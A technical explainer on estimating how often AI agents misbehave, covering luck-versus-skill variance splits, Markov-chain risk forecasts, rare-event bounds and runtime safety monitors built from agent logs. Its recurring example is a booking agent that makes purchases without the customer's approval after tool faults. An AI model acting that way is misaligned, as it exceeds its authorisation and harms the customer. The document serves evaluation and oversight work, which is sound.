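Variance within tasks can come from the agent as well as the environment. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) examines the training of language-model agents whose tools fail at random, and finds that 87–88% of the variance in the training updates arises within tasks. The paper warns against treating this figure as the environment's share, because it combines the agent's randomness, the schedule of faults and the interaction between them.

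A tester can separate these with a crossed design, preparing several fault schedules and several agent seeds and running every pairing. The average for each schedule shows the environment's separate effect, and the average for each seed shows the agent's. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) used such a design for two other sources, the reward function that a language model writes and the randomness of training with it. With only one run per pairing, the design could not separate interaction from leftover noise. Another set of estimates in the paper put training randomness at 124–440% of the total. Impossible shares like these can arise when a tester estimates each variance separately from a few runs.

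Running each pairing of agent seed and environment seed at least twice would show how much noise the seeds don't explain, such as noise from rounding differences on shared servers. Even then, the agent's separate effect is hard to interpret, because once the histories of two runs diverge, an agent seed that leads to a purchase in one run has no particular tendency to do so in the other.

### Luck in poker

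Cloud and Laber developed their method partly because American courts have had to decide whether poker is mainly a game of skill or of chance. They treat the dealer as an extra player who acts at random. The dealer's share is the variance across deck orders in the average profit the same people would earn if they played each order many times.

One study analysed 150,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against the AI program DeepStack, including 45,000 by self-described professionals. A neural network learned to predict each player's profit from the cards alone, and the variance of its predictions was used to estimate how much of the variance in profit came from the cards. The cards explained 2% or less of the variance for 28 of the 33 human players. The player with the highest share, 48.5%, had played only 76 hands. The network may not have captured all of the cards' influence,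 which would make all the shares too low.

Poker still involves luck despite the low share of variance from chance events, as Cloud and Laber explain with rock paper scissors. If both players choose at random, the result is pure luck, but the share from chance events is zero because the game has no dealer. If a machine that picks at random replaces one player, its share is also zero, because the other player's average result over their own random choices is zero whatever the machine picks. Anyone playing against the machine would still call the result luck, and all of that luck comes from the interaction between the two choices. In poker, a good card is worth little if everyone folds and a great deal after heavy betting, and averaging over the betting hides most of the difference. The low share supports the narrower conclusion that the order of the deck alone seldom favours one player by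 much.

### Skill and luck, step by step

Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, divide the result of a single run instead of the variance over many runs. They treat the environment's randomness as the choices of a second player, "nature", and measure how much each choice by either player changes the expected result. Leaving out the discount they apply to later rewards, their formula is

$$G = V(s_0) + \sum_t \big[A(s_t, a_t) + B(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\big]$$

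*G* is the return, the total reward in the run, and *V*(*s*) is the average total reward still to come from state *s*. *A*, the skill term, is the change in the expected total when the agent picks action *a*ₜ. *B*, the luck term, is the further change when the environment moves to the next state. Each step's *A* and *B* add up to the reward at that step plus *V*(*s*ₜ₊₁) − *V*(*s*ₜ). When the steps are summed over the run, the intermediate values of *V* cancel, so the formula is exact.

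If the "reward" is 1 for an unapproved purchase and 0 otherwise, *V* is the forecast at each point. In the fault example, the forecast starts at 2%. A fault raises it to 20%, giving a luck term of +0.18, while a sound search lowers it to 0%, giving a luck term of −0.02. After a fault, buying raises the forecast to 100%, for a skill term of +0.80, and asking lowers it to 0%, for a skill term of −0.20. In a run with an unapproved purchase, the starting forecast and the two terms add up to the reward: 0.02 + 0.18 + 0.80 = 1.

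Over many runs, the luck terms have a variance of 0.1 × 0.18² + 0.9 × 0.02² = 0.0036, and the skill terms have a variance of 0.1 × (0.2 × 0.80² + 0.8 × 0.20²) = 0.016. These are 18% and 82% of the total variance, the same shares as in the split with the fault first.

The variances add up because the terms are uncorrelated. Whatever has happened so far, the agent's next term averages zero over the agent's policy, and the environment's next term averages zero over the environment's probabilities. The product of an earlier and a later term therefore also averages zero. This holds only if the runs come from the policy used to calculate the terms. If a forecaster takes logs from the old agent, which buys after 20% of faults, but calculates the terms for a new version that buys after 10%, the agent's term after a fault averages 0.2 × 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.1 instead of zero. The formula still gives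 the right total for each run, but the variances are no longer guaranteed to add up.

"Skill" is a misleading name for the agent's part in a forecast of misbehaviour, because it includes every random choice that changes the outcome. It also leaves out some of the agent's choices. In Pan and Schölkopf's example, two people pick lottery numbers and one wins. All numbers are equally likely to win, so the picks have no skill term and the draw accounts for the whole prize. If the organisers had secretly drawn the numbers before selling tickets, and the forecaster's state included them, the same formula would attribute the whole prize to the pick. A forecaster who uses this method therefore has to state whether an event counts when it happens or when the agent can see it.

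Calculating the luck terms also requires the probability of every possible response from the environment. Pan and Schölkopf trained a separate model to approximate these probabilities and tested the method on simplified Atari games. Including luck improved learning in the games with randomness and made no difference in the others. For an agent that uses real tools, a forecaster would have to estimate *V* by restarting the agent from each step many times, and the sampling error in those estimates would make both skill and luck look larger than they are.

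### Correcting test results for luck

The same idea can make tests more precise. In 2015 the poker program Claudico lost to professional players by more than nine big blinds (the larger forced bet) per 100 hands. Professionals consider that a huge margin, but after 80,000 hands the result was only on the edge of statistical significance. Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2017), in *AIVAT*, address this problem by subtracting estimated luck from each result. For a chance event with possible outcomes *a*, of which *o* happened, the basic correction is

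$$k = \sum_a P(a)\,u(a) - u(o)$$

where *u* is an estimate of how well the player will do after each outcome. The correction lowers the score of a player who received good cards and raises the score of one who received bad cards. It averages zero whatever *u* is, since *u*(*o*) averages to the first term. A poor *u* therefore makes the method less effective without biasing the result.

Earlier methods made this correction only for chance events. AIVAT also applies it to the choices of any player whose strategy the evaluator knows, because those choices are random draws with known probabilities too. It also averages over the private cards that the known player could have held, since the opponent couldn't see them and would have acted the same way. When Burch and colleagues tested AIVAT on a no-limit poker program playing itself, it reduced the standard deviation per hand from 25.96 chips to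 8.10. The number of hands needed for a given precision is proportional to the variance, so an evaluator using AIVAT needs about a tenth as many.

Correcting for chance events alone reduced the standard deviation to 21.29, which removes a third of the variance, whereas Cloud and Laber attribute only 0–2% to chance. The players were different, but the order of events probably explains most of the gap. The correction measures each card's value given the betting so far, so it includes the interaction between the card and earlier bets, which Cloud and Laber average out.

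Suppose a tester injects faults into the booking agent's runs with a probability of 10%. By chance, 1,000 runs contain 140 faults and 28 unapproved purchases, a purchase rate of 2.8%. If *u* is 0.2 after a fault and zero otherwise, the correction is −0.18 for each run with a fault and +0.02 for each run without one. The corrections add up to −8, which lowers the count from 28 to 20 and the rate to 2.0%. In this example, correcting for faults removes only 18% of the variance. Removing the rest would require the agent's own probability of buying after each fault, which the tester could get from token probabilities or many restarts. The method also depends on the true probability of a fault. A tester who injects faults knows it, but a forecaster working from live logs has to estimate it, and any error in the estimate biases the result.

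*Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) shows how the method can go wrong. The paper uses 10,000 hands that the program Pluribus played against professionals. Pluribus lost chips overall, but its developers' AIVAT analysis estimated that it was winning, with less than a third of the standard error of the raw chip results. Kim and Sandholm tuned *u* on the same hands they were evaluating. One version of *u* made all 14 players appear to win by enormous margins, which is impossible because one player's gain is another's loss. Other versions made any player they chose appear to have won or lost, with overwhelming statistical significance. The guarantee against bias holds only if the evaluator fixes *u* before seeing the data.

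Kim and Sandholm also propose giving less weight to hands where *u* is uncertain. This reduced the standard error from 99 to 75 thousandths of a big blind per hand, equivalent to needing 43% fewer hands. However, their *u* was poor, and the standard error with no correction was 88, so the saving compared with the raw results is about 27%. They acknowledge that the weights can introduce bias if they are correlated with the results. Such bias seems likely for rare misbehaviour, because *u* will tend to be least certain in the unusual situations that lead to it, and the weighting would make those runs count for less.

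### The entropy of a trajectory

Oh and colleagues divide uncertainty with entropy, a measure of how unpredictable something is. For an event with possible outcomes of probability *p*ⱼ, the entropy in bits is −∑ *p*ⱼ log₂ *p*ⱼ, so a fair coin toss has one bit. Since the probability of a trajectory is a product of agent and environment terms, its entropy is a sum of them:

$$U(\text{trajectory}) = U(E_0, O_0) + \sum_{i=1}^{T}\big[\,U(A_i \mid E_{i-1}, O_{i-1}) + U(O_i \mid A_i, E_i)\,\big]$$

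In the fault example, the fault contributes 0.47 bits. The agent's choice contributes 0.72 bits in the tenth of runs where it arises, or 0.07 bits averaged over all runs. The agent therefore accounts for 13% of the entropy, compared with 82% of the variance for the same order of events.

The two figures differ because entropy measures how hard the whole trajectory is to predict, including details that don't affect the target behaviour. If the agent also opened half of its messages with "Hello" and half with "Hi", that would add one bit of entropy and raise the agent's share to 70% without changing the risk. Oh et al. point out that entropy alone also can't distinguish between an agent that doesn't know what to do and one that has several equally good actions to choose from.

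In their tests, the unpredictability of the agent's actions predicted even ordinary failure poorly. They ran GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 on simulated customer-service tasks and averaged each of two measures of unpredictability over each run. The chance that a failed run scored higher than a successful one ranged from 47% to 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. Entropy can help a tester find points where runs diverge, but it can't replace an estimate of how often the divergence leads to harm.

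### Tracing the effect of one decision

An investigator examining a single bad run may want to know how one decision contributed to the outcome. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that changes one action in a recorded run and estimates how the outcome would have changed. It then divides that difference into the effect that occurs through later decisions and the effect that occurs through the environment.

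Their main example is a simulated patient with sepsis, whom a clinician and an AI assistant treat together. In the recorded run, the treatment fails. If the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10 and given vasopressors instead of mechanical ventilation, the treatment would have had an 82% chance of success. To divide these 82 percentage points, Triantafyllou and colleagues first keep the original treatment at step 10 but have the clinician and the AI make the later decisions they would have made after the change. This alone gives a 37.4% chance of success. Letting the patient's condition respond to the new treatment as well adds the other 44.6 points. Later decisions therefore account for 45.6% of the effect, and the patient's condition accounts for 54.4%.

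They suggest using such figures to assign blame. The AI's later responses account for 26.5% of the effect, so a clinician who couldn't have predicted those responses would be blamed for only the other 73.5%.

Interaction causes the same difficulty here as it does for variance. In a grid-world experiment, the effect through the agents alone and the effect through the environment alone did not add up to the total. Suppose the booking agent picks a slow search site, the fare rises during the wait, and the agent buys without asking, so the customer pays more than agreed. With a faster site, the fare would have stayed the same and the agent would have asked. Either change alone would have prevented the overcharge, so each seems to account for the whole effect. The formula of Triantafyllou and colleagues counts the agent's later decisions first, so it attributes the whole effect to them and none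 to the environment, but counting the environment first would do the reverse.

The method also relies on assumptions that testers can't confirm from logs. Several causal models can fit the same recorded runs but give different predictions of what would have happened after a different action. Triantafyllou and colleagues assume that the sources of randomness are independent and that each affects the next state in an orderly way, and they acknowledge that such assumptions often fail in practice. They ran both of their experiments in simulators. With a real booking agent, a tester can restart the model from the decision being studied but can't make the airline's fares move exactly as they would have.

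### Runs selected by their outcome

Some AI models learn to act by imitating successful runs, so they can learn to repeat actions that succeeded only by luck. A decision transformer, for example, learns to predict the next action from the current state and the reward the run went on to earn. When an operator specifies a high reward, the model takes the actions that accompanied high rewards in its training data.

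*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) uses a simple gambling game to show the problem. One action always gives a reward of 1. Another sometimes gives 1 but loses 2.5 on average. Among the recorded runs that ended with a reward of 1, two-thirds took the safe action and a third gambled and won. A model that imitates these runs averages 1 × 2/3 − 2.5 × 1/3 ≈ −0.17, however much data it learns from. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example, in which one action has a 1% chance of a reward of 100 and another always gives 10. A model that aims for the highest recorded reward chooses the first and averages 1.

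Both teams fix this by removing information about the environment's random events from the outcome the model aims for. Paster and colleagues sort runs into groups that reveal nothing about how those events turned out, and label each run with its group's average reward. In the gambling game, their method earned the full 1.0, compared with −0.02 for the decision transformer. They also prove that a model trained by imitation can reliably reach an outcome only if selecting runs with that outcome leaves the environment's probabilities unchanged.

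A forecaster who studies only bad runs violates the same condition. In the fault example, every run with an unapproved purchase contains a fault, so a forecaster who looked only at those runs would estimate both the exposure rate and the conditional rate at 100%. The forecaster has to count faults among all runs, and unapproved purchases among all runs with a fault, including the 80% in which the agent asked first.

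## Computing the forecast with Markov chains

An agent that keeps retrying after a fault can have infinitely many possible trajectories, so a forecaster can't add up their probabilities one by one. Probabilistic verification models the system as a set of states and solves a few equations instead.

Take the booking agent whose search tool develops a fault in 10% of runs, and which buys without approval in 20% of the runs with a fault. Suppose that this 20% builds up over several steps. At each step after the fault, the agent does one of four things:

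| Action | Agent's probability | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Buys without approval | 2% | The purchase goes through |
| Asks the customer | 3% | The run ends safely |
| Searches again | 50% | The search works in 10% of cases, which ends the run safely, and fails in 90% |
| Rereads the page | 45% | Nothing changes |

### From a decision process to a probability

The actions and their consequences form a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability of each next state after each action. An MDP describes the environment but doesn't specify which actions the agent chooses. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

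The middle column of the table is the agent's policy. Adding it to the MDP gives a Markov chain, which has only states and the probabilities of moving between them. If π(*k* | *i*) is the probability that the agent takes action *k* in state *i*, and *P*(*j* | *i*, *k*) is the probability that state *j* follows, the chain moves from *i* to *j* with probability

$$P_\pi(j \mid i) = \sum_k \pi(k \mid i)\,P(j \mid i, k)$$

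In the example, each step after the fault leads to an unapproved purchase with probability *a* = 0.02 and to a safe end with probability *s* = 0.03 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.08. Otherwise, the fault continues.

Let *h*(*i*) be the chance of ever reaching the bad state from state *i*. It is 1 in the bad state itself and 0 in any state from which the bad state is out of reach. In every other state,

$$h(i) = \sum_j P_\pi(j \mid i)\,h(j)$$

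After the fault, this becomes *h* = *a* + (1 − *a* − *s*)*h*, so *h* = *a*/(*a* + *s*) = 0.02/0.10 = 20%. Multiplying by the 10% exposure rate gives 2% for the whole run.

If the software limits how long the agent can keep trying, the chance of a purchase within *T* steps of the fault is

$$\frac{a}{a+s}\left[1-(1-a-s)^T\right]$$

which is 13.0% for ten steps and 17.6% for 20. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which applies the mathematics of software reliability to agents, gives the same formula for a chain with one unfinished state, and a matrix version for larger chains:

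$$h_T = (I-Q^T)(I-Q)^{-1}r$$

*Q* holds the probabilities of moving between unfinished states, *r* holds the probabilities of moving directly from each unfinished state to the outcome of interest, and *I* is the identity matrix. The entries of (*I* − *Q*)⁻¹ give the average number of visits to each state. In the example, the agent spends an average of 1/0.10 = 10 steps in the fault.

Programs called model checkers, such as PRISM and Storm, solve these equations for much larger systems. Ordinary model checking decides whether a system can break a rule at all, while probabilistic model checking, as *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) explains, calculates how likely a system is to reach an unsafe state. Without a policy, a model checker can give only the highest and lowest probabilities over all possible choices of action. The highest satisfies

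$$h_{\max}(i) = \max_k \sum_j P(j \mid i,k)\,h_{\max}(j)$$

The booking agent could always buy or always ask, so the highest probability is 100% and the lowest is 0%. A useful forecast therefore requires knowing the agent's policy.

When the agent takes several steps after a fault, the conditional rate depends partly on the environment. If repeated searches worked half the time instead of a tenth, *s* would rise to 0.28, and the conditional rate would fall from 20% to 6.7% without any change in the agent. A forecaster should therefore record the policy and the environment's responses separately and combine them only at the end. That way, when the search tool changes, the forecaster has to remeasure only the responses.

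### Three treatments of an unknown environment

The forecaster may not know how often a repeated search works. Using one exact number anyway can involve what *Sensitivity analysis for finite Markov chains in discrete time* (2014) calls "unwarranted precision". The alternatives are to use an interval or to assume the worst:

| Assumed chance that a repeated search works | Unapproved purchases after a fault |
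|---|---|
| Single probability: 10% | 20% |
| Interval: 5% to 30% | 10% to 27% |
| Worst case: the environment always responds in the most harmful way, so searches never work | 40% |

An interval can also express uncertainty about the agent. Suppose the forecaster knows only that *a* is between 0.01 and 0.03 and *s* is between 0.05 and 0.10. The risk rises with *a* and falls with *s*, so it is at least 0.01/0.11 ≈ 9% and at most 0.03/0.08 = 37.5%. This range doesn't show which values are more likely, and it is only as reliable as the intervals for *a* and *s*. If each of those has a 95% chance of containing the true value, the range has at least a 90% chance of containing the true risk.

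The worst case does not use exposure rates. If it covers the fault as well as the repeated searches, every run has a fault, and the forecast for a whole run rises from 2% to 40%. The higher forecast is reasonable if a dishonest website is trying to push the agent into buying, but it greatly overstates the risk if the tool fails by accident.

Robust MDPs include all three treatments. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) explains that a robust MDP replaces the exact transition probabilities with a set of possible ones, from which an imaginary opponent called "nature" chooses. If the set has only one member, the result is an ordinary MDP. An interval MDP gives each transition probability its own range, and if every range runs from 0 to 1, nature can choose any response. Most of this research looks for the policy that does best against nature. A forecaster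 already has a policy to evaluate, so only nature's choices remain open.

Separate ranges can be too pessimistic when two probabilities have a common cause. Suppose an agent overpays only if a search fails and the payment then goes through. Both calls use the same network, and each works with the same unknown probability *r*, between 0.5 and 0.9. The risk is (1 − *r*)*r*, which is at most 25%. With separate ranges, the worst case combines 0.5 for the search with 0.9 for the payment, which gives 45%. This upper limit is valid but almost twice as high as necessary. Suilen and colleagues note that such links also affect how hard a robust MDP is to solve, so a forecaster may accept a looser limit that is easier to compute.

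Unknown correlations can also make a forecast too low. If two filters each miss 5% of unapproved purchases, 0.25% will get past both if their errors are independent, but up to 5% will if the filters tend to miss the same ones. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) calculates upper limits on the chance that an agent breaks a security rule that hold whatever the correlations between such imperfect detectors.

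### Which transition matters most

Sensitivity analysis shows which probabilities a forecaster should measure most carefully. For the booking agent after a fault,

$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial a} = \frac{s}{(a+s)^2} = 8, \qquad \frac{\partial h}{\partial s} = -\frac{a}{(a+s)^2} = -2$$

Adding one percentage point to *a* therefore raises the forecast by about 8 points, and adding the same amount to *s* lowers it by about 2. The effect of a small change is the average number of visits to the state, times the change in probability, times the risk at the new destination minus the risk at the old one. For *a*, that is 10 × 0.01 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.08.

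The uncertainty in each probability also matters. In the intervals above, *s* has a wider range than *a*. Varying *a* alone moves the forecast between 11% and 27%, while varying *s* alone moves it between 17% and 29%. Measuring *a* more precisely would still narrow the forecast more than doing the same for *s*, but not four times as much.

The same calculation can help an overseer choose between remedies. Either halving *a* by retraining the agent or doubling *s* by giving it more safe ways out would lower the risk after a fault from 20% to 11%.

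Larger models need software to find the important transitions. Badings, Junges and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Sensitivity Analysis for Parametric Robust Markov Chains*, calculate these derivatives for models with over a million states and thousands of parameters, and can identify a chosen number of the most influential parameters. Derivatives are accurate only for small changes, and *Measuring the Unmeasurable* recommends using them to decide which changes to run a new test on.

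### Chains learned from agents' logs

Nobody can write down a language agent's full policy, so researchers estimate the chain by counting moves in recorded runs. Wang and Wei (2025), in *ProbGuard*, give the example of a household agent that turned on the stove after 31 of 184 visits to the state "stove off, agent in the kitchen", so the estimated probability of that move is about 17%. Their monitor uses PRISM to calculate the chance that a run in its current state will stay safe, and intervenes when that chance falls below a threshold.

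They tested it on simulated household tasks with a GPT-4o-mini agent, building each chain from 30 recorded runs per task. Without the monitor, 40.63% of runs were unsafe and 59.38% completed the task. When the monitor stopped every run whose chance of staying safe fell below 90%, only 2.60% were unsafe, but only 10.42% completed the task. The monitor must therefore have stopped many runs that would have ended well. When it warned the agent instead of stopping it, 14.07% of runs were unsafe and 47.74% completed the task.

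The same method works on learned policies without a language model. Wang and Wei applied it to Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules, by observing only the car and its surroundings. With a threshold of 30%, the monitor raised no false alarms on safe runs and warned before the violation in all seven test scenarios, but three warnings came less than a second ahead. At 50% it flagged three-quarters of the safe cases, and at 70% it flagged all of them. Wang and Wei attribute these false alarms mainly to the strict thresholds. The scenarios used to build the chains may also have contributed, because they were designed to produce traffic violations and would make dangerous situations seem more common than they are in ordinary driving.

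Chains built from so few runs can't forecast rare behaviour. Wang and Wei add one imaginary observation to every possible move, so that a move missing from the logs doesn't get a probability of zero. In a state with 184 visits and four possible next states, a move that never occurred gets a probability of 1/188, or about 0.5%, which could be many times the true rate. They calculate that they would need between 530 and 100,000 runs of the household tasks for a general guarantee of accuracy to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence. Even that margin is far too wide for estimating a risk of 0.1%.

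Two related projects learn MDPs, which keep the agent's choice of tool separate from the tool's response. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) describes a prototype for an agent that repairs software. Developers define the model's states by hand, and the paper reports no measured results. *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the hand-made states with a decision tree that groups situations by which tool the agent tends to use next. The researchers built a model from 1,000 traces of file operations and tested it on 1,000 traces with deliberate anomalies. The model detected unusual trace lengths and unusual proportions of reading and writing, but it raised many false alarms about the proportions, probably because some states were too broad. The researchers have not yet built the step that would split such states automatically.

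Both projects use Storm to calculate the highest chance of success over all possible tool choices, and *TriCEGAR* also calculates the lowest chance of failure. These are best cases, so they can make an agent look safer than it is. For example, the lowest chance of an unapproved purchase is zero for any booking agent that could always ask for approval. A forecaster can avoid this by including how often the agent makes each choice, which can be counted from the same logs. In Koohestani's example, after a hypothesis the repair agent searches the code in 75% of cases and looks for similar function calls in the other 25%, but the calculation of the highest chance of success does not use these figures.

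The largest of these studies, *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez et al., 2026), builds chains from 12 public collections of agent runs. Each state is a kind of step, such as a search or an edit, and the chains have between 7 and 43 states. On customer-service tasks, separate chains for four language models shared 80–92% of their main transitions. So a forecaster may be able to keep much of the chain's structure when the model changes, but still has to measure the new model's probabilities.

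Cho and colleagues also tested how well a chain in the style of *ProbGuard* could identify runs that would fail. Across five collections, it ranked a failed run as riskier than a successful one 64% of the time on average, even with the best of 20 settings chosen for each collection. Guessing would score 50%. Their own classifier, which also used details such as message lengths and error rates, averaged 82%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to *ProbGuard*, which normally uses safety-related states defined by experts, but it suggests that a chain leaves out useful information when its states record only the type of the most recent step.

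### When merged states hide the agent's memory

A language agent acts on its whole history, while a chain with few states treats many different histories as the same. Counting every history as its own state would avoid this, but Suilen and colleagues point out that the chain would then have infinitely many states. Most long histories would also appear in the logs only once. *State-Centric Decision Process* (2026) argues that more data alone can't solve the problem, because language environments have no fixed list of states and the useful distinctions depend on the goal. For example, a forecast of unapproved purchases needs states that record whether the customer has accepted a fare, and a forecast of overspending needs states that record the total spent so far.

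Suppose a new booking agent repeats a failed search until the search succeeds or has failed three times. Each repeat fails half the time. After a third failure, the agent buys without asking in 20% of cases and asks the customer in the rest. Of 1,000 runs with a first failure, 500 have a second and 250 have a third, so 50 runs, or 5%, contain an unapproved purchase.

A forecaster who uses a single state for "the search has just failed" would count 1,750 visits to that state and 50 purchases, or 2.9% per visit. The table compares the resulting forecasts with the true probabilities:

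| Chance of an unapproved purchase | True probability | Forecast with one merged state |
|---|---|---|
| After a first failure | 5% | 5% |
| After a first failure, if the software ends the run two steps later | 0% | 4.1% |
| After a third failure | 20% | 5% |
| After a first failure, if repeated searches fail 90% of the time | 16.2% | 12.5% |

The two figures in the first row had to agree. If every recorded run has ended and the forecaster uses plain counts, a chain always reproduces the overall rate in the logs, however much memory it leaves out. This is because the number of visits to a state equals the number of runs that start there plus the number of moves into it, and the chain's equations preserve that balance. Matching the overall rate is therefore no evidence that the states are good enough.

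The forecaster could have found the overall rate by counting, so a chain is useful mainly for the other kinds of question, where missing memory does cause errors. In this example, a forecaster would conclude that the step limit prevents less than a fifth of purchases, when it prevents all of them. A monitor set to warn at a 10% risk would never do so, even after a third failure.

Comparing a chain that uses only the current state with one that also uses the previous state can reveal missing memory. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* selects the second chain if it improves the fit by more than a penalty for its extra parameters. On 15 sets of artificial runs with two-step memory, this comparison detected the memory every time, while a test based on how long successful runs took never did. The paper's full method also predicted the chance of success within a given number of steps to within 5.3 percentage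 points on new runs. But those runs came from artificial Markov chains, so the result doesn't show that real agents behave like Markov chains.

Cho and colleagues measured how much earlier steps help predict the next one in real runs of the coding agent SWE-agent. Knowing the previous step reduced the uncertainty about the next one from 2.16 bits to 1.06, knowing the previous two reduced it to 0.80, and knowing the previous three reduced it only to 0.79. A short memory therefore seems enough to predict what kind of step usually comes next. But these figures are averages over all steps, so they would barely change if a rare behaviour depended on something much earlier. The step labels also leave out the content of messages, such as a customer's remark that they need a ticket today.

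### Richer states and simulation

The simplest fix is to include the missing memory in the state. For the agent that buys only after three failures, separate states for the first, second and third failure would correct every forecast in the table. But each state then has less data, and only 250 of the 1,750 visits are to the state where purchases happen.

The number of states grows quickly when the forecaster doesn't know which part of the history matters. With 24 kinds of step, remembering the last three gives 24³ = 13,824 possible states. Cho and colleagues tried a standard algorithm that produced between 382 and 59,510 states. Its average error in predicting the next step was 3.40 bits, compared with 2.44 for simple step frequencies, which ignore the history, and 0.93 for their small chains.

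It is therefore better to add only features that change the conditional rate. A tester can look for them by restarting the agent several times from each of many recorded points in the same state. If the rates differ between points by more than chance would explain, the state is too broad. More data won't fix this error, and Wang and Wei acknowledge that their statistical guarantees don't cover it.

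Statistical model checking avoids the choice of states. The tester runs the agent many times in a real or simulated environment and counts how often the target behaviour occurs, so the agent keeps its whole history. For a behaviour with probability *p*, the number of independent runs needed to estimate *p* to within a fraction *d* of its value, with 95% confidence, is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{1.96^2\,(1-p)}{p\,d^2}$$

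Estimating a risk of 0.1% to within a fifth of its value takes about 96,000 runs. Every change in the conditions requires new runs, whereas with a Markov chain it requires only a new calculation. If the environment is simulated, the estimate also includes the simulator's errors, which the next section covers.

Restarting the agent from recorded time-outs reduces the number of runs needed. If the agent buys without asking after 5% of time-outs, about 1,800 restarts are enough to estimate that rate to within a fifth of its value. Simulation can also test a chain where it is most likely to be wrong. For example, before relying on the chain's forecast for a new step limit, a tester can run the agent with that limit and compare the results with the forecast.

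## Estimating how wrong the forecaster's model may be

The accuracy of a Markov chain's forecast depends on the accuracy of its probabilities. Those probabilities may come from too few runs, and small errors in them can add up over a long run. The tests used to estimate them may also differ from real use, and more runs of the same tests don't correct for that difference.

### Intervals for rare events

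Suppose the booking agent buys without approval after 2 of 40 time-outs. The usual margin of error, 1.96 standard errors either side of 5%, gives a range from −1.8% to 11.8%, but a rate can't be negative. An exact binomial interval avoids this problem. For *k* events in *n* independent runs, its limits *p*_L and *p*_U solve

$$\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}p_L^{\,j}(1-p_L)^{n-j} = 0.025, \qquad \sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}p_U^{\,j}(1-p_U)^{n-j} = 0.025$$

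The lower limit is the rate at which a count at least as high as the observed one would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which a count at least as low would occur 2.5% of the time. The interval runs from 0.6% to 17% for 2 purchases after 40 time-outs, and from 2.4% to 9.0% for 10 after 200. A forecaster can use these intervals directly as the ranges in an interval Markov model.

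If no events occur, the lower limit is zero, so the forecaster can put the whole 5% on the upper side. The upper limit is then the rate at which *n* clean runs in a row would have a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is about 3.0. (Software that splits the 5% between the two sides gives about 3.7/*n*.)

Showing that a behaviour occurs in fewer than one run in a million therefore takes about 3 million runs in which it never occurs. An agent with a true rate of exactly one in a million would pass this test only 5% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, an agent would need a true rate of about one in 28 million. If the behaviour occurs once, the tester needs about 4.7 million runs in total to support the same claim.

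Conditional tests can reduce this number. If corrupted fares occur in 0.1% of runs, their contribution stays below one in a million as long as the conditional rate is below 0.1%. Running 3,000 tests with corrupted fares can show this if all of them are clean. But those tests give no information about the other 99.9% of runs. The forecaster must either test ordinary runs millions of times or have some other reason to think they are safe.

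The rule also assumes that runs are independent, but restarts from the same conversation are not. Even if 3 million restarts from 1,000 recorded conversations are all clean, up to 0.3% of conversations could still contain a trigger, which is 3,000 times the one-in-a-million target.

A forecaster who needs a single estimate after seeing zero events can add half an event to the count. Williams and colleagues do this by estimating each rate as (*K* + ½)/(*N* + 1), where *K* is the number of events and *N* the number of responses. Zero events in 3 million runs then gives an estimate of about one in 6 million, but the upper limit is still one in a million. To estimate the rate more precisely without more runs, the forecaster has to assume a shape for the risk, such as the straight line that Jones and colleagues fit to the riskiest queries.

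### Separating chance from ignorance with several models

An interval for one rate is easy to calculate, but an environment can have thousands of situations, most with little data. Researchers in model-based reinforcement learning face this problem because they train agents inside a simulation that a neural network has learned from recorded data. The agent may learn to exploit errors in the simulation.

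A common remedy is to train several models and compare their predictions. If model *m* predicts an average outcome μ_m with variance σ_m², and μ̄ is the average prediction of all *M* models, the law of total variance gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(y) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2}_{\text{chance}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{ignorance}}$$

The first term is the average variance that the models predict, and the second is their disagreement. For a yes-or-no event with predicted probability *p*_m, the average is *p*_m and the variance is *p*_m(1 − *p*_m). The table shows three sets of 20 models that all put the average chance of an unapproved purchase after a time-out at 5%:

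| Predictions of the 20 models | Chance | Ignorance | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All predict 5% | 0.0475 | 0 | 0.0475 |
| Sixteen predict 0%, four predict 25% | 0.0375 | 0.0100 | 0.0475 |
| Nineteen predict 0%, one predicts 100% | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |

*Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) applies this split to a neural network whose weights have a probability distribution instead of fixed values. Each draw of the weights gives a different model, and an extra random input represents chance. One test used 750 training points, most of them in three clusters. The ignorance term was largest in the gaps between the clusters, where more data would help most, but the total variance didn't reveal these gaps.

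They then trained controllers on recorded data from two simulators, one of industrial machinery and one of a wind turbine. On the industrial task, a controller trained without regard to uncertainty had high costs when run in the simulator, and the learned model predicted those costs less accurately after about 20 steps. Penalising ignorance during training lowered the costs and brought the predicted costs closer to the actual ones. Penalising chance as well made the results worse on this task but better on the wind turbine, where turbulence is a large source of cost.

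Depeweg and colleagues also show that the ignorance term equals the expected squared error of the learned model, but only if the true system is a random draw from the same distribution as the models. If all the models are wrong in the same way, their disagreement is too small to reflect that error.

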